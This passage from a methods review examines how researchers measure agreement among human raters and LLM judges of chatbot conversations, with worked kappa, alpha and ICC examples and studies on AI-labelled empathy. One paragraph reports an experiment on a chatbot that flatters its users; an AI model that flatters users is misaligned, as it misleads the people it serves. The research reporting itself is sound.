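*AttuneBench* had too few annotators to show what makes some observers better than others. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, which compares authors' own emotion labels with those of outside readers, is larger. The researchers collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States. Six people labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five LLMs from 2023 and 2024 also labelled the posts.

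Majority votes among LLMs agreed better with the authors' own emotion labels than majority votes among human readers did. Averaged over the emotions, F1 was 0.40 for the LLMs, 0.32 for readers who shared the author's demographics and 0.28 for readers who differed. The LLMs scored higher because they found 50% of the emotions that authors reported, against 29% and 24% for the two groups of readers. In all three groups, 36% to 38% of the emotions named were ones the author had also named. Readers who shared the author's demographics matched or beat the LLMs on grief, sadness and curiosity.

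The effect of shared demographics is statistically significant but small. Individual readers, as opposed to majority votes, had an average F1 of 0.30 with shared demographics and 0.28 without. Telling the LLMs the author's age, gender and race left their median F1 at 0.4. The *AttuneBench* pilot shows that a small study can exaggerate this kind of effect. With two annotators, sharing the participant's gender had a correlation of 0.78 with better predictions, but this fell to 0.40 when a third annotator joined. Matching raters to users may be worth doing if it is easy, but it won't make observers reliable at reading feelings.

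The wording of the posts probably matters more. Readers and LLMs matched authors' labels very well when the posts used words like "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on Reddit comments cut off from their discussions, and on a post introducing a pet dove, whose owner had labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Some authors also chose "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional. Authors' labels are the best standard available for feelings, but an author may have misjudged the label or clicked carelessly, and no outsider can check.

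### Students, crowdworkers and developers

Researchers often assume that expertise makes for better ratings. Finch and colleagues tested this in 2023 on the ABC-Eval conversations, so their results concern chatbots from 2020 and 2021, but few other studies have put several kinds of rater to work on the same chats. They compared the 46 students who had talked with the chatbots with three groups of observers: 32 SurgeHQ crowdworkers, eight other students from the same university, and three people who were developing a different chatbot. These are the alphas for dialogue-level Likert ratings:

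| Observers | Emotional understanding: with each other | Emotional understanding: with participants | Proactivity: with each other | Proactivity: with participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Other students | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

The developers agreed with each other far more than the other groups did, but their ratings were no closer to those of the people who had been in the conversations. The developers worked on the same project and may have learned to look for the same faults. The exact figures are shaky because there were only three developers and 25 conversations that two of them had rated. Still, researchers could easily miss this gap between reliability and validity, because if they had used only the developers, they would have seen good agreement and had no reason to doubt the scores.

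Low agreement on single conversations had less effect on comparisons between chatbots, because averaging partly cancels out individual raters' quirks. When Finch and colleagues replaced one group of non-developers with another, the gaps between the chatbots' Likert ratings usually changed little. They also cite an earlier study of 15 Alexa Prize chatbots in which average scores from users and from Amazon employees correlated at 0.93. The developers, however, saw larger differences between the chatbots than everyone else did, and Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to find out what ordinary people would think. For more factual qualities, such as whether a chatbot contradicted itself, they recommend observers, because taking part in a conversation can colour a rater's judgement.

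Recruitment also limits who can rate. Students were keen to chat with the bots, but several attempts to find students who would only read transcripts brought in eight people.

### Telling raters that an AI wrote the reply

All four groups knew they were rating chatbots. In studies that compare chatbots with people, that knowledge can change the result. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak had people describe a difficult situation in their lives, read a reply, and rate how heard they felt. Some replies came from an AI and others from a person, and the researchers labelled each reply as AI or human regardless of who had written it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. In USC Marshall's account of the study, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, Wakslak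 says the two effects were similar in size and essentially cancelled each other out. The AI would therefore have come out ahead if recipients had thought people wrote every reply, but truthful labels would have shown essentially no difference.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same penalty in nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI had written the replies, and the researchers varied only the label. Recipients rated replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive, but their ratings dropped if they suspected that the human had used AI to help. In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a class project, Zhao (2025) repeated one of the experiments with a newer model and 272 people. The difference between the labels was 0.47 standard deviations, against 0.34 in the original.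 It was smallest, and not statistically significant, for understanding someone's feelings. It was larger for sharing the feelings and caring about the person, which people have most reason to doubt an AI can do.

Third-party raters seem to mind an AI label less than recipients do, perhaps because recipients care more about whether anybody was really listening. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people read replies to other people's good and bad experiences. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line volunteers, whether or not they knew which were which. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found no clear label effect in its first experiment on relationship advice, but 288 of the 931 participants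 couldn't correctly recall their instructions. In the second experiment, which showed the label on every page, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5. It also lowered agreement that the author seemed to have felt something similar, from 3.41 to 3.08.

Leaving out the label doesn't remove the problem, because raters guess whether a person or an AI wrote the reply. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, a study of AI-written political messages, 39% of people who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. If Rubin and colleagues are right about suspicion, such guesses add variation to the scores that is unrelated to the replies. But a label makes little difference when people already know they are talking to an AI. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic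 AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people on a chatbot that flatters its users, a basic notice that the system was an AI had no significant effect on how understood, validated and cared for people felt.

What raters should know therefore depends on the comparison. Researchers comparing two chatbots should tell every rater that both are AI systems and hide which is which. Researchers comparing a chatbot with people should either hide the source or assign labels at random, and ask raters at the end who they think wrote each reply. If the aim is to predict how users will respond to a product, raters should know it is an AI, since the users will. Even then, high scores don't mean that people will choose it. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between accurately labeled human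 and AI replies. People chose the human more often, but when they chose the AI, they rated its replies higher.

### Error, or a real difference between people

Two raters may disagree because one misread the transcript, misunderstood the question or clicked carelessly. They may also disagree because they want different things from a conversation. If half of a chatbot's users like being asked about their feelings and the other half find it intrusive, the average score will be mediocre, and adding raters will only make that average more precise.

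Asking the same raters again after a few weeks is the most direct way to tell whether they disagree because of noise or because they hold different views. If they contradict their earlier answers about as often as they contradict each other, most of the disagreement is noise. If they repeat their own answers but still differ from other people's, they hold different views. Few studies ask raters twice, and in *AttuneBench* only one annotator saw his own conversation again, which is too small a sample to draw conclusions from.

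If each rater scores several texts and several raters score each text, researchers can also calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from the raters and how much from the texts. When Festor and colleagues did this, differences between raters accounted for 27% to 32% of the variation, depending on the question, and differences between texts for 19% to 22%. The remaining half combines mistakes with individual reactions to particular texts, and separating the two requires the same people to rate the same texts again. Some raters gave higher scores than others, and part of this reflected their attitude to AI, since people with a more positive view of it scored the texts higher. If each rater scores both systems in a comparison, a general tendency to score high or low affects both and cancels out.

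Carelessness shouldn't depend on a rater's age, attitudes or history, so if older raters dislike a joke that younger ones enjoy, they probably do have different opinions. Training also helps separate confusion from real disagreement, because clearer instructions reduce confusion, as they apparently did in the ABC-Eval pilots. But training can also produce agreement by teaching raters the researchers' own opinion. That is fine when a question has a right answer, such as whether a reply repeated earlier advice. It defeats the purpose when the question is whether the rater would want to hear that advice, so researchers should then report the spread of answers along with the average.

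Whether a user felt dismissed is a fact about that user, so when observers disagree about it, the remedy is to ask the user. Researchers may instead accept the disagreement as a legitimate difference in taste, because questions about feelings seem subjective.

### When an LLM judge can stand in

LLM judges are cheap and fast enough to score every conversation instead of a sample. The results above also show that human observers aren't very hard to match. Older LLMs matched authors' emotion labels better than people did, and in the *AttuneBench* pilot the average model was about as good as the annotators at yes-or-no preferences. When a human rater would have to guess from the transcript, an LLM often guesses just as accurately.

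*AttuneBench* also shows how a judge can go wrong. Each of the eleven models drafted its own replies, and Mistral Large scored them for qualities such as helpfulness and emotional fit. Yet Mistral Large picked the participants' preferred replies only 51.7% of the time, so it was hardly able to identify which replies people liked. In a smaller test with 25 conversations, the models also received participants' psychological profiles. Opus 4.7 then predicted preferences better than in any other test, but its draft score fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Lubrano and colleagues attribute the drop to its output format. They may be right, but people would need to read the drafts to be sure. They treat the judge's scores as supplementary and provide a tool for rescoring the drafts with other judges.

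Agreement among several LLMs is only weak evidence that their ratings are right. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, the LLMs generally agreed with each other more than people did, but the median kappa between their majority vote and the writers' own labels was only 0.32. Models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

An LLM judge can reasonably replace human observers on questions about what the text contains, if researchers have checked it against people on the same question and similar conversations. It should agree with careful human raters about as well as they agree with each other, the standard used in the 2025 comparison of experts, crowdworkers and LLMs on empathy. The judge should also be a different model from the ones it scores, and researchers should repeat the check for each new version of the judge.

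Checking judgments of what users wanted requires the users' own answers, since even the best model in *AttuneBench* chose the preferred reply only about 65% of the time. No judge can replace participants when the claim is that users felt heard. Rubin and colleagues gave people AI-written replies under two different labels and got different ratings, a difference that a judge reading only the words could not detect.

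## Measuring how far raters agree

Researchers can use several measures of agreement to check whether an LLM judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. These measures can give very different results for the same scores.

Suppose that two raters, A and B, read the same ten conversations separately and score the flow of each from 1 to 5.

| Conversation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
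|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Rater B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4.2 |

They gave the same score to four conversations and were never more than a point apart. For a quality as vague as flow, many people would call that decent agreement. These are the usual statistics:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 40% |
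| Agreement within one point | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval version) | 0.52 |
| Intraclass correlation, ICC(2,1) | 0.53 |

### Two kappas

Cohen's kappa compares how often two raters match with how often they would match by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is 4 out of 10, or 0.40. Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each assigned their own mix of scores at random. A gave three 5s, five 4s, one 3 and one 2. B gave three 5s, six 4s and one 3. Both would give a 5 with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, both a 4 with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and both a 3 with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. B never gave a 2, so they would never agree on that score. The total is 0.40, so kappa is (0.40 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.

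That looks disastrous because Cohen's kappa ignores the order of the scores. It treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad a mismatch as a 1 against a 5. This makes sense for yes-or-no behaviour labels, but not for a scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook on building LLM systems, advises always reporting weighted kappa for ratings from 1 to 5, because it penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

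weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

The quadratic version squares the difference between two scores, so a one-point difference counts as 1, a two-point difference as 4, and a four-point difference as 16. A and B differed by one point on six conversations and agreed on the other four, so their average disagreement is 0.6.

Chance disagreement is the average squared difference over the 100 pairs formed by matching each of A's ten scores with each of B's ten. A's three 5s contribute 30 in total, the five 4s contribute 20, the 3 contributes 18 and the 2 contributes 52. The total is 120, or 1.2 per pair, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.6/1.2 = 0.50. With linear weights, which use the plain difference instead of its square, kappa is only 0.23, so a paper that reports "weighted kappa" should name the weights.

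Rater A's single 2 accounts for 52 of the 120 points. Without the ninth conversation, which both raters scored lowest, quadratically weighted kappa falls from 0.50 to 0.12. Most of the measured agreement therefore comes from both raters recognizing that one conversation was bad. That agreement is real, so the 0.50 isn't an error, but ten conversations are far too few for a stable figure.

### Alpha and the intraclass correlation

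Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as weighted kappa:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The interval version of alpha also uses squared differences, so observed disagreement is again 0.6. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference over all pairs of the twenty scores, regardless of who gave them. Here it is 1.24, so alpha is 1 − 0.6/1.24 = 0.52. If alpha treated the scores as unordered categories, it would be 0.04. Researchers like alpha because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which are common since crowdworkers seldom all score the same conversations.

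The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is a share of variance. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, split each score into an overall average, the true difference between this subject and the average one, the rater's bias, and noise. For chatbot ratings the subjects are conversations, so:

ICC = variance between conversations / (variance between conversations + variance between raters + noise)

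ICC(2,1) is the version that treats both the conversations and the raters as samples from larger groups. The "1" means that the result describes the score of a single rater. With n conversations and k raters, the estimate is

ICC(2,1) = (MSC − MSE) / (MSC + (k − 1) × MSE + (k/n) × (MSR − MSE))

Each MS is a mean square, a measure of spread. The overall average in the example is 4.1.

- MSC, the spread between conversations, is k times the sum of squared gaps between each conversation's average and 4.1, divided by n − 1. That is 2 × 4.4 / 9 = 0.978.
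- MSR, the spread between raters, is n times the sum of squared gaps between each rater's average and 4.1, divided by k − 1. That is 10 × 0.02 / 1 = 0.200.
- MSE is the spread left over. The squared gaps between all twenty scores and 4.1 add up to 11.8. Conversations account for 8.8 of that and raters for 0.2, which leaves 2.8, and dividing by (n − 1) × (k − 1) gives 0.311.

So ICC(2,1) is 0.667 / (0.978 + 0.311 − 0.022) = 0.53.

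Quadratically weighted kappa, interval alpha and the ICC are close here because they are mathematically related. Wong and Paritosh (2022) note in *k-Rater Reliability* that statisticians showed in 1973 that quadratically weighted kappa and the ICC are equivalent. The remaining gaps come from how each formula corrects for a small sample. For Likert ratings, the choice among these three matters much less than avoiding plain Cohen's kappa.

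### When every score is a 4 or a 5

Even the right statistic can give a strange result if a chatbot is consistently good. Suppose raters A and B score 20 conversations, and both give a 5 to 18 of them. On one of the other two, A gives a 4 and B gives a 5. On the last, A gives a 5 and B gives a 4. They match on 90% of conversations and are always within a point. But each rater gave a 5 to 95% of conversations, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05. Weighted kappa is the same, because the raters used only two scores.

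Raters can agree on most items and still have a low kappa, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports an example in which people scored summaries of legal rulings. Their scores for the form of the summary matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, but both the linearly and the quadratically weighted kappa were −0.11.

The kappa formula is working correctly. It measures whether raters can tell these particular conversations apart, and in the example they can't, since B gave a 5 to the conversation that A rated lowest. The 90% exact agreement and average of 4.95 support the claim that the chatbot's conversations nearly always flowed well, but the ratings provide no evidence about which conversations flowed better.

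When scores bunch up like this, a study should report percentage agreement and how many times raters gave each score. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percentage agreement next to alpha and kappa because safety tests often get nearly all "no" answers.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa and reports raw agreement and two substitutes. PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) is calculated as if chance would spread scores evenly over the categories. Gwet's AC1 uses a low estimate of chance agreement when one category dominates. For the 20 conversations, counting 4 and 5 as the only categories, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89. But two raters who gave every conversation a 5 without reading it would get a 1 on both, so neither is much use without the distribution of scores.

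Researchers can also avoid the problem by adding conversations from a weaker chatbot. This raises the ICC even if raters are no better at judging the good chatbot, because more of the variance lies between conversations. A study that mixes strong and weak chatbots should therefore report agreement for each chatbot separately as well as overall.

### "Moderate", "fair" or "weak"

Papers often attach a word to an agreement statistic. The best-known words come from the statisticians Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". They gave no evidence for the boundaries, and other people have drawn them elsewhere. *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research* uses McHugh's stricter labels for kappa. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of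 repaired heel fractures, uses Cicchetti's labels for the ICC, and *Scoring reading parameters*, about an eye-clinic reading test, uses Koo and Li's. The worked example fares differently under each:

| Convention | Statistic | Value in the example | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | 0.50 (weighted) | Moderate |
| McHugh | Kappa | 0.50 (weighted) | Weak |
| Cicchetti | ICC | 0.53 | Fair |
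| Koo and Li | ICC | 0.53 | Moderate |
| Krippendorff | Alpha | 0.52 | Too low to use |

In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for conflict resolution and project management. After several rounds of practice together, their kappas ranged from 0.45 to 0.64, which the paper calls moderate. However, 0.45 is weak on McHugh's scale, and 0.64 is substantial on Landis and Koch's.

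Kappa also depends on the number of categories and how common each one is, not just on the raters' skill. Two raters who each label 85% of messages correctly and make their mistakes independently have a kappa of 0.49 on a yes-or-no question where the correct answer is yes for half the messages. With five equally common categories, their kappa is 0.66. On a yes-or-no question where the correct answer is yes for only 5% of messages, as may be the case when raters look for messages that ignore the user, it is 0.15. On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement is moderate in the first case, substantial in the second and slight in the third, although the raters are equally accurate in all three.

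How much agreement is enough depends on how the scores will be used. A single-rater reliability of 0.3 may be enough to compare two chatbots on averages from hundreds of conversations, but it is far too low for using one rater's scores to choose which conversations a developer should read.

### What averaging does, and what it leaves behind

The ICC(2,1) of 0.53 applies to one rater's scores, but studies usually publish averages over several raters, which are more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If r is the reliability of a single rater, the reliability of an average over k raters is

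k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average of A and B thus has a reliability of 2 × 0.53 / 1.53, or 0.69. The formula is more encouraging still for qualities on which single raters agree poorly:

| Raters averaged | Reliability if one rater has 0.33 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.83 |

Going from one rater to three raises the reliability of the average rating by 0.27, while going from five to ten raises it by only 0.12. Researchers who want a reliability of at least 0.80 need nine raters per conversation, since eight fall just short.

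Wong and Paritosh checked the Spearman-Brown formula on real ratings. They used WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had scored from 1 to 10 for similarity of meaning. One person's scores had a reliability of 0.59, and the average of 13 had 0.95. They then twice collected 13 new ratings per pair from workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. The averages of the two new groups agreed with an alpha of 0.94, compared with 0.57 for single ratings. The formula's predictions from two ratings per pair came very close to the measured values for averages of up to 13 ratings. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both the single-rater figure, which describes how well the rating process works, and the averaged figure, which describes the data that people will use.

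However, averaging reduces only the errors that differ from rater to rater. If every rater gives an extra point to a chatbot that writes long, warm messages, the average over a thousand raters will still be one point too high.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows that two groups of raters can each look reliable and still disagree with each other. The data were 1,600 news summaries, written by 16 systems about the same 100 articles, which three experts and five crowdworkers had scored for qualities such as coherence. The averaged coherence scores had a reliability of 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, but the correlation between the two sets of averages was only 0.04.

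The crowdworkers agreed with one another (reliability 0.83), so they weren't answering at random. Their scores depended partly on which article a summary was about, but hardly at all on which system had written it. The system explained about 1% of the variation in their scores across the four qualities, no more than chance would produce, but 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores. A ranking of the 16 systems by the crowdworkers' average scores would therefore have reflected only noise.

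Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right. In a second round, the experts could see each other's first scores, which probably raised their agreement. Narayanan also tested only one dataset, which contained summaries rather than conversations. Still, the developers who rated the ABC-Eval conversations similarly agreed far better with each other than with the participants.

LLM judges can share a bias as well. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) instructed seven LLMs to play people with different degrees of ADHD, and three of the seven also rated how strongly the symptoms showed. The three judges agreed well, with an ICC(2,1) of 0.90. Because this agreement could reflect shared biases, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had five psychologists rate 20 of the texts. The ICC between the average human and the average LLM score was 0.95, but with only 20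 texts the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 0.99. The interval for the judges' agreement with each other is also wide, from 0.70 to 0.95, even though they rated 3,473 texts, probably because three judges are too few to establish how much judges differ in strictness.

### Thirty-six ratings that are worth twenty

Most tests of whether a difference is significant assume that every rating is a separate piece of evidence. Ratings from the same person aren't, because a generous rater is generous every time. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

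design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of ratings each person gives, and the ICC is the correlation between ratings by the same person. Dividing the total number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings that would carry the same information.

The averages Wei and colleagues published suggest that each rater gave each statement one score. If their twelve raters had instead scored each of their three sets separately, there would be 36 ratings per statement. Assuming a correlation of 0.4 between ratings by the same person, the design effect would be 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8, and the 36 ratings would be equivalent to 36 / 1.8 = 20 independent ones.

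Having the same twelve raters score more sets wouldn't have helped much. If each had scored a hundred, the 1,200 ratings would still be equivalent to slightly fewer than 30 independent ones, because the equivalent number can't exceed the number of raters divided by the correlation. Recruiting more raters is usually better than giving each one more to read.

Even 20 is too high, because the calculation ignores two other links between the ratings. The excerpts overlap, so raters who picked different sets may have read some of the same text. Also, only six people held the conversations, so if one of them was unusually chatty, that affected much of what the raters saw.

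Even small correlations within groups matter when the groups are large. The ABC-Eval comparisons of behaviour labels used about 480 messages per chatbot, 15 from each of 32 conversations. If messages in the same conversation had a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect would be 2.4, and the 480 messages would provide as much information as 200 independent ones.

### Strict raters and careless ones

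A third rater, C, who scored each of the ten conversations one point lower than B would rank them in the same order and choose the same best and worst. But B and C would never give the same score, and their Cohen's kappa would be −0.32, their quadratically weighted kappa 0.42 and their ICC(2,1) 0.44.

Liljequist and colleagues recommend also calculating the consistency ICC in such cases, which leaves the variance between raters out of the formula. For B and C it is 1. When the consistency ICC is much higher than the ordinary ICC, some raters are stricter than others. For A and B the two ICCs are almost equal, at 0.52 and 0.53, so there is no sign that either rater is stricter.

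Researchers can remove differences in strictness by standardising each rater's scores. They subtract the rater's average from each score and divide by the rater's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. B and C then have identical scores. A's 2 for the ninth conversation becomes −2.1 and B's 3 becomes −1.9, so both raters placed it about two standard deviations below their own average.

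Standardising is fair only if raters saw conversations of similar quality. Otherwise, someone who happened to read the worst ones looks strict. Each rater must also give enough scores for their average and standard deviation to be reliable. Standardised scores are only relative, so a chatbot can score above average when all the chatbots are poor. Researchers should therefore publish the raw averages as well.

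The best-known use of this method on chatbots predates current LLMs. Organisers of ConvAI2, a chatbot competition, had discarded their live human ratings because many of the conversations were senseless, offensive or did not follow the instructions. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) tried to show that crowdworkers could provide better ratings. They tested ten chatbots, made from five designs, each with and without a set persona.

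Each worker held six conversations in random order, five with ordinary chatbots and one with a chatbot that Ji and colleagues had deliberately broken. The broken chatbot replied with random lines from its training data, with some words replaced by words from other lines. After each conversation, the worker used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how much they agreed with seven statements, such as that the chatbot stayed on topic or that it kept repeating itself. Ji and colleagues kept only workers who had rated the ordinary chatbots significantly higher than the broken one, and standardised their scores.

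In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed the check. Those who failed took slightly longer per conversation than those who passed (7.0 minutes against 6.5), so they had not simply rushed. The check also caught people who gave everything high marks, who would have passed the more common test of giving a known good example a high score. Correlations between two people's ratings were close to random among workers who failed, while the most common values among those who passed were between 0.6 and 0.7.

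Ji and colleagues then repeated the whole study. The overall scores of the ten chatbots in the two runs had a correlation of 0.969. The correlation was about 0.9 or higher for six of the seven statements, but only 0.65 for whether the chatbot was obviously a machine. Single ratings can be noisy and still give repeatable averages, which is the Spearman-Brown effect on a larger scale. Here, each chatbot's score came from an average of about 108 conversations in the first run and 84 in the second.

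The correlation of 0.969 between the two runs is less impressive than it sounds, because the ten chatbots ranged from fairly good to very poor for their time, and any sensible method would rank such a group in roughly the same order twice. When Ji and colleagues tested pairs of chatbots for significant differences, 18% of the verdicts changed between the runs. Both runs also drew workers from the same site and gave them the same instructions, so any bias those workers shared would have appeared in both. The deliberately broken chatbot used to check workers is probably too easy to spot among current chatbots. Passing that check would show that a worker was paying attention, but not that they could tell a tactful reply from a merely polite one. A better control today might be a strong chatbot with one planted fault, such as forgetting what the user said five messages ago.

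### Separating raters, conversations and chatbots

Standardising removes differences between raters before the analysis. A mixed model, a kind of regression, estimates them along with everything else:

score = overall average + chatbot + conversation + rater + leftover

The model estimates how much variance each part contributes. For A and B, who rated a single chatbot, the estimates are 0.33 for conversations, −0.01 for raters and 0.31 for the leftover variance. Variance can't be negative, so the estimate for raters in practice means zero.

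To separate differences between raters from differences between chatbots, a study needs each rater to score more than one chatbot and each conversation to have more than one rater. Otherwise a lenient rater can't be told apart from a good chatbot, or a conversation's quality from its rater's mood. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used mixed models on their ADHD ratings and found that the assigned severity accounted for 89.5% of the variance, the choice of LLM for 2.6% and the wording of the instructions for 0.6%. But they had averaged the three judges' scores first, so their analysis has no term for raters and can't show how much the judges contributed. The 89.5% is high partly because the study ranged from no symptoms to severe ones.

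Variance estimates are most useful for planning the next study. For example, a study of one chatbot might have six users and twelve raters, with six ratings of each user's chat and three ratings from each rater, for 36 ratings in total. If differences between users contribute a variance of 0.2, differences between raters 0.4 and leftover variation 0.4, the variance of the chatbot's average score is 0.2/6 + 0.4/12 + 0.4/36 = 0.078. Its square root, 0.28, is the standard error, which is roughly how far the average would typically be from the one a huge study would find.

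| Study | Standard error | Worth this many independent ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 users, 12 raters, 36 ratings | 0.28 | 13 |
| Same people, 72 ratings | 0.27 | 14 |
| 12 users, 12 raters, 36 ratings | 0.25 | 16 |
| 6 users, 24 raters, 72 ratings | 0.24 | 18 |
| 12 users, 24 raters, 72 ratings | 0.20 | 26 |

With the same assumed correlation of 0.4 between one rater's scores, accounting for the users as well reduces the effective number of ratings from 20 to 13, out of 36 collected. Doubling the number of scores from the same raters would add almost no information, while adding six users would help even if the total number of ratings stayed the same.

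### What a study should report

- The number of users, conversations, raters and ratings, and how many ratings each rater gave and each conversation received.
- How often raters chose each score, for every question, as well as the average.
- Exact agreement and agreement within one point, together with a quadratically weighted kappa, interval alpha or ICC. The paper should name the exact version and give a confidence interval.
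- The reliability of one rater and of the averages the paper uses.
- Agreement within each chatbot, if the study mixes strong and weak ones.
- The quality check, how many raters failed it, and whether the results change if they stay in.
- Raw averages alongside any standardised ones.
- Uncertainty for each average or comparison that takes account of repeated raters, users and conversations.
- The individual ratings, without names, so that other people can calculate whatever is missing.

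## Rating conversational flow and topic changes

Raters can answer some questions about flow by checking the transcript, such as whether a reply addressed the last message, contradicted or repeated something the chatbot had already said, or changed the subject. Other questions depend on taste, such as whether a change of subject felt natural or the chatbot moved on too quickly. Recent studies provide some evidence that raters agree more on the questions they can check, but the gap is smaller than one might expect. Some of the highest agreement figures also come from material that hardly resembles a live chat.

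### Agreement on replies and on whole conversations

In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, Joko (2026) had 109 crowdworkers rate 467 conversations between people and nine recommendation chatbots. Workers had to pass a quiz on the definitions and score every reply before they could score a conversation as a whole. Joko also planted test questions that experts had already answered, and excluded workers who agreed with the experts less than 30% of the time.

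At least three workers scored each of the 2,235 replies. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 for relevance, meaning whether a reply made sense and met the user's interests, but only 0.38 for whether it would make the user want to carry on talking. Raters can judge relevance largely from the text, but they have to guess whether the user would want to continue. Workers also spent only about eight seconds on each judgment, which may be enough to see that a reply is irrelevant but leaves little time to check it against the earlier conversation.

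Alpha averaged 0.44 across Joko's seven questions, most of which concern the recommendations. It averaged 0.33 on AB-ReDial, an older set of ratings on the same seven qualities, with an alpha of 0.53 for relevance. Joko takes the higher average as a sign of better ratings, and the quiz and test questions probably helped. But Joko's conversations come from chatbots of widely varying quality, while those in AB-ReDial are between two people, and a wide spread in quality can raise alpha by itself.

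In *LoCar*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) covered more aspects of flow. They tested Korean-language assistants that answer drivers' questions about the car and help with navigation. Three annotators independently judged each of 803 items, nearly always with a yes or no, and gave a short reason. Jeong and colleagues measured agreement on the yes-or-no questions with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

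The annotators agreed most on rules of language. Korean speakers show formality mainly through sentence endings, and kappa for whether a reply kept to the required style was 0.95 for casual speech, 0.80 for everyday polite speech and 0.65 for formal speech. Kappa was 0.66 for whether a recommendation suited the driver's circumstances, such as the time or place. Agreement was lower on how the assistant managed the conversation, with a kappa of 0.44 for whether it remembered what the driver had said earlier, 0.35 for whether it reacted properly when the driver questioned an answer, and 0.33 for whether it asked the driver to clarify unclear requests.

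In one of the clarification items, a driver complains about the traffic and asks about public transport. The assistant describes a bus route and a subway route, then asks which one the driver prefers. Most annotators accepted this as clarification, but the researchers' LLM judges rejected it because the assistant had offered answers before asking anything. Both views are reasonable, since some people want a quick list to choose from and others want the assistant to find out what they need first. Jeong and colleagues examined 18 cases in which the LLM judges had rejected a clarification or an offer of help that most annotators accepted. They considered 15 ambiguous, and the annotators had disagreed about those too.

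Better definitions would not remove all of this disagreement. Jeong and colleagues traced disagreement on 696 of their first 1,908 judgments mainly to unclear definitions, discarded the affected items, and collected another 1,200 judgments with clearer instructions. After these changes, the kappa for clarification was only 0.33.

Small gaps between their kappas mean little, though. All three annotators agreed on 26 of the 40 items about remembering earlier details and on 26 of the 40 about revising an answer after the driver changed the request. The kappa was lower for remembering (0.44) than for revising (0.52) because "yes" was a more common answer to the question about remembering.

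Faults that develop over a whole conversation are harder to agree on. In *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025), LLMs played both the users and the chatbots, and people with professional training in linguistics looked for faults in the chatbots' messages. They gave one yes or no per fault for each conversation. A conversation counted as incoherent if the chatbot contradicted itself or said something that did not follow from what came before, and as irrelevant if it brought in unrelated content. Two annotators read the same 100 conversations in each of four languages. These are their alphas, with factual errors for comparison:

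| Fault | English | Chinese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Incoherent | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
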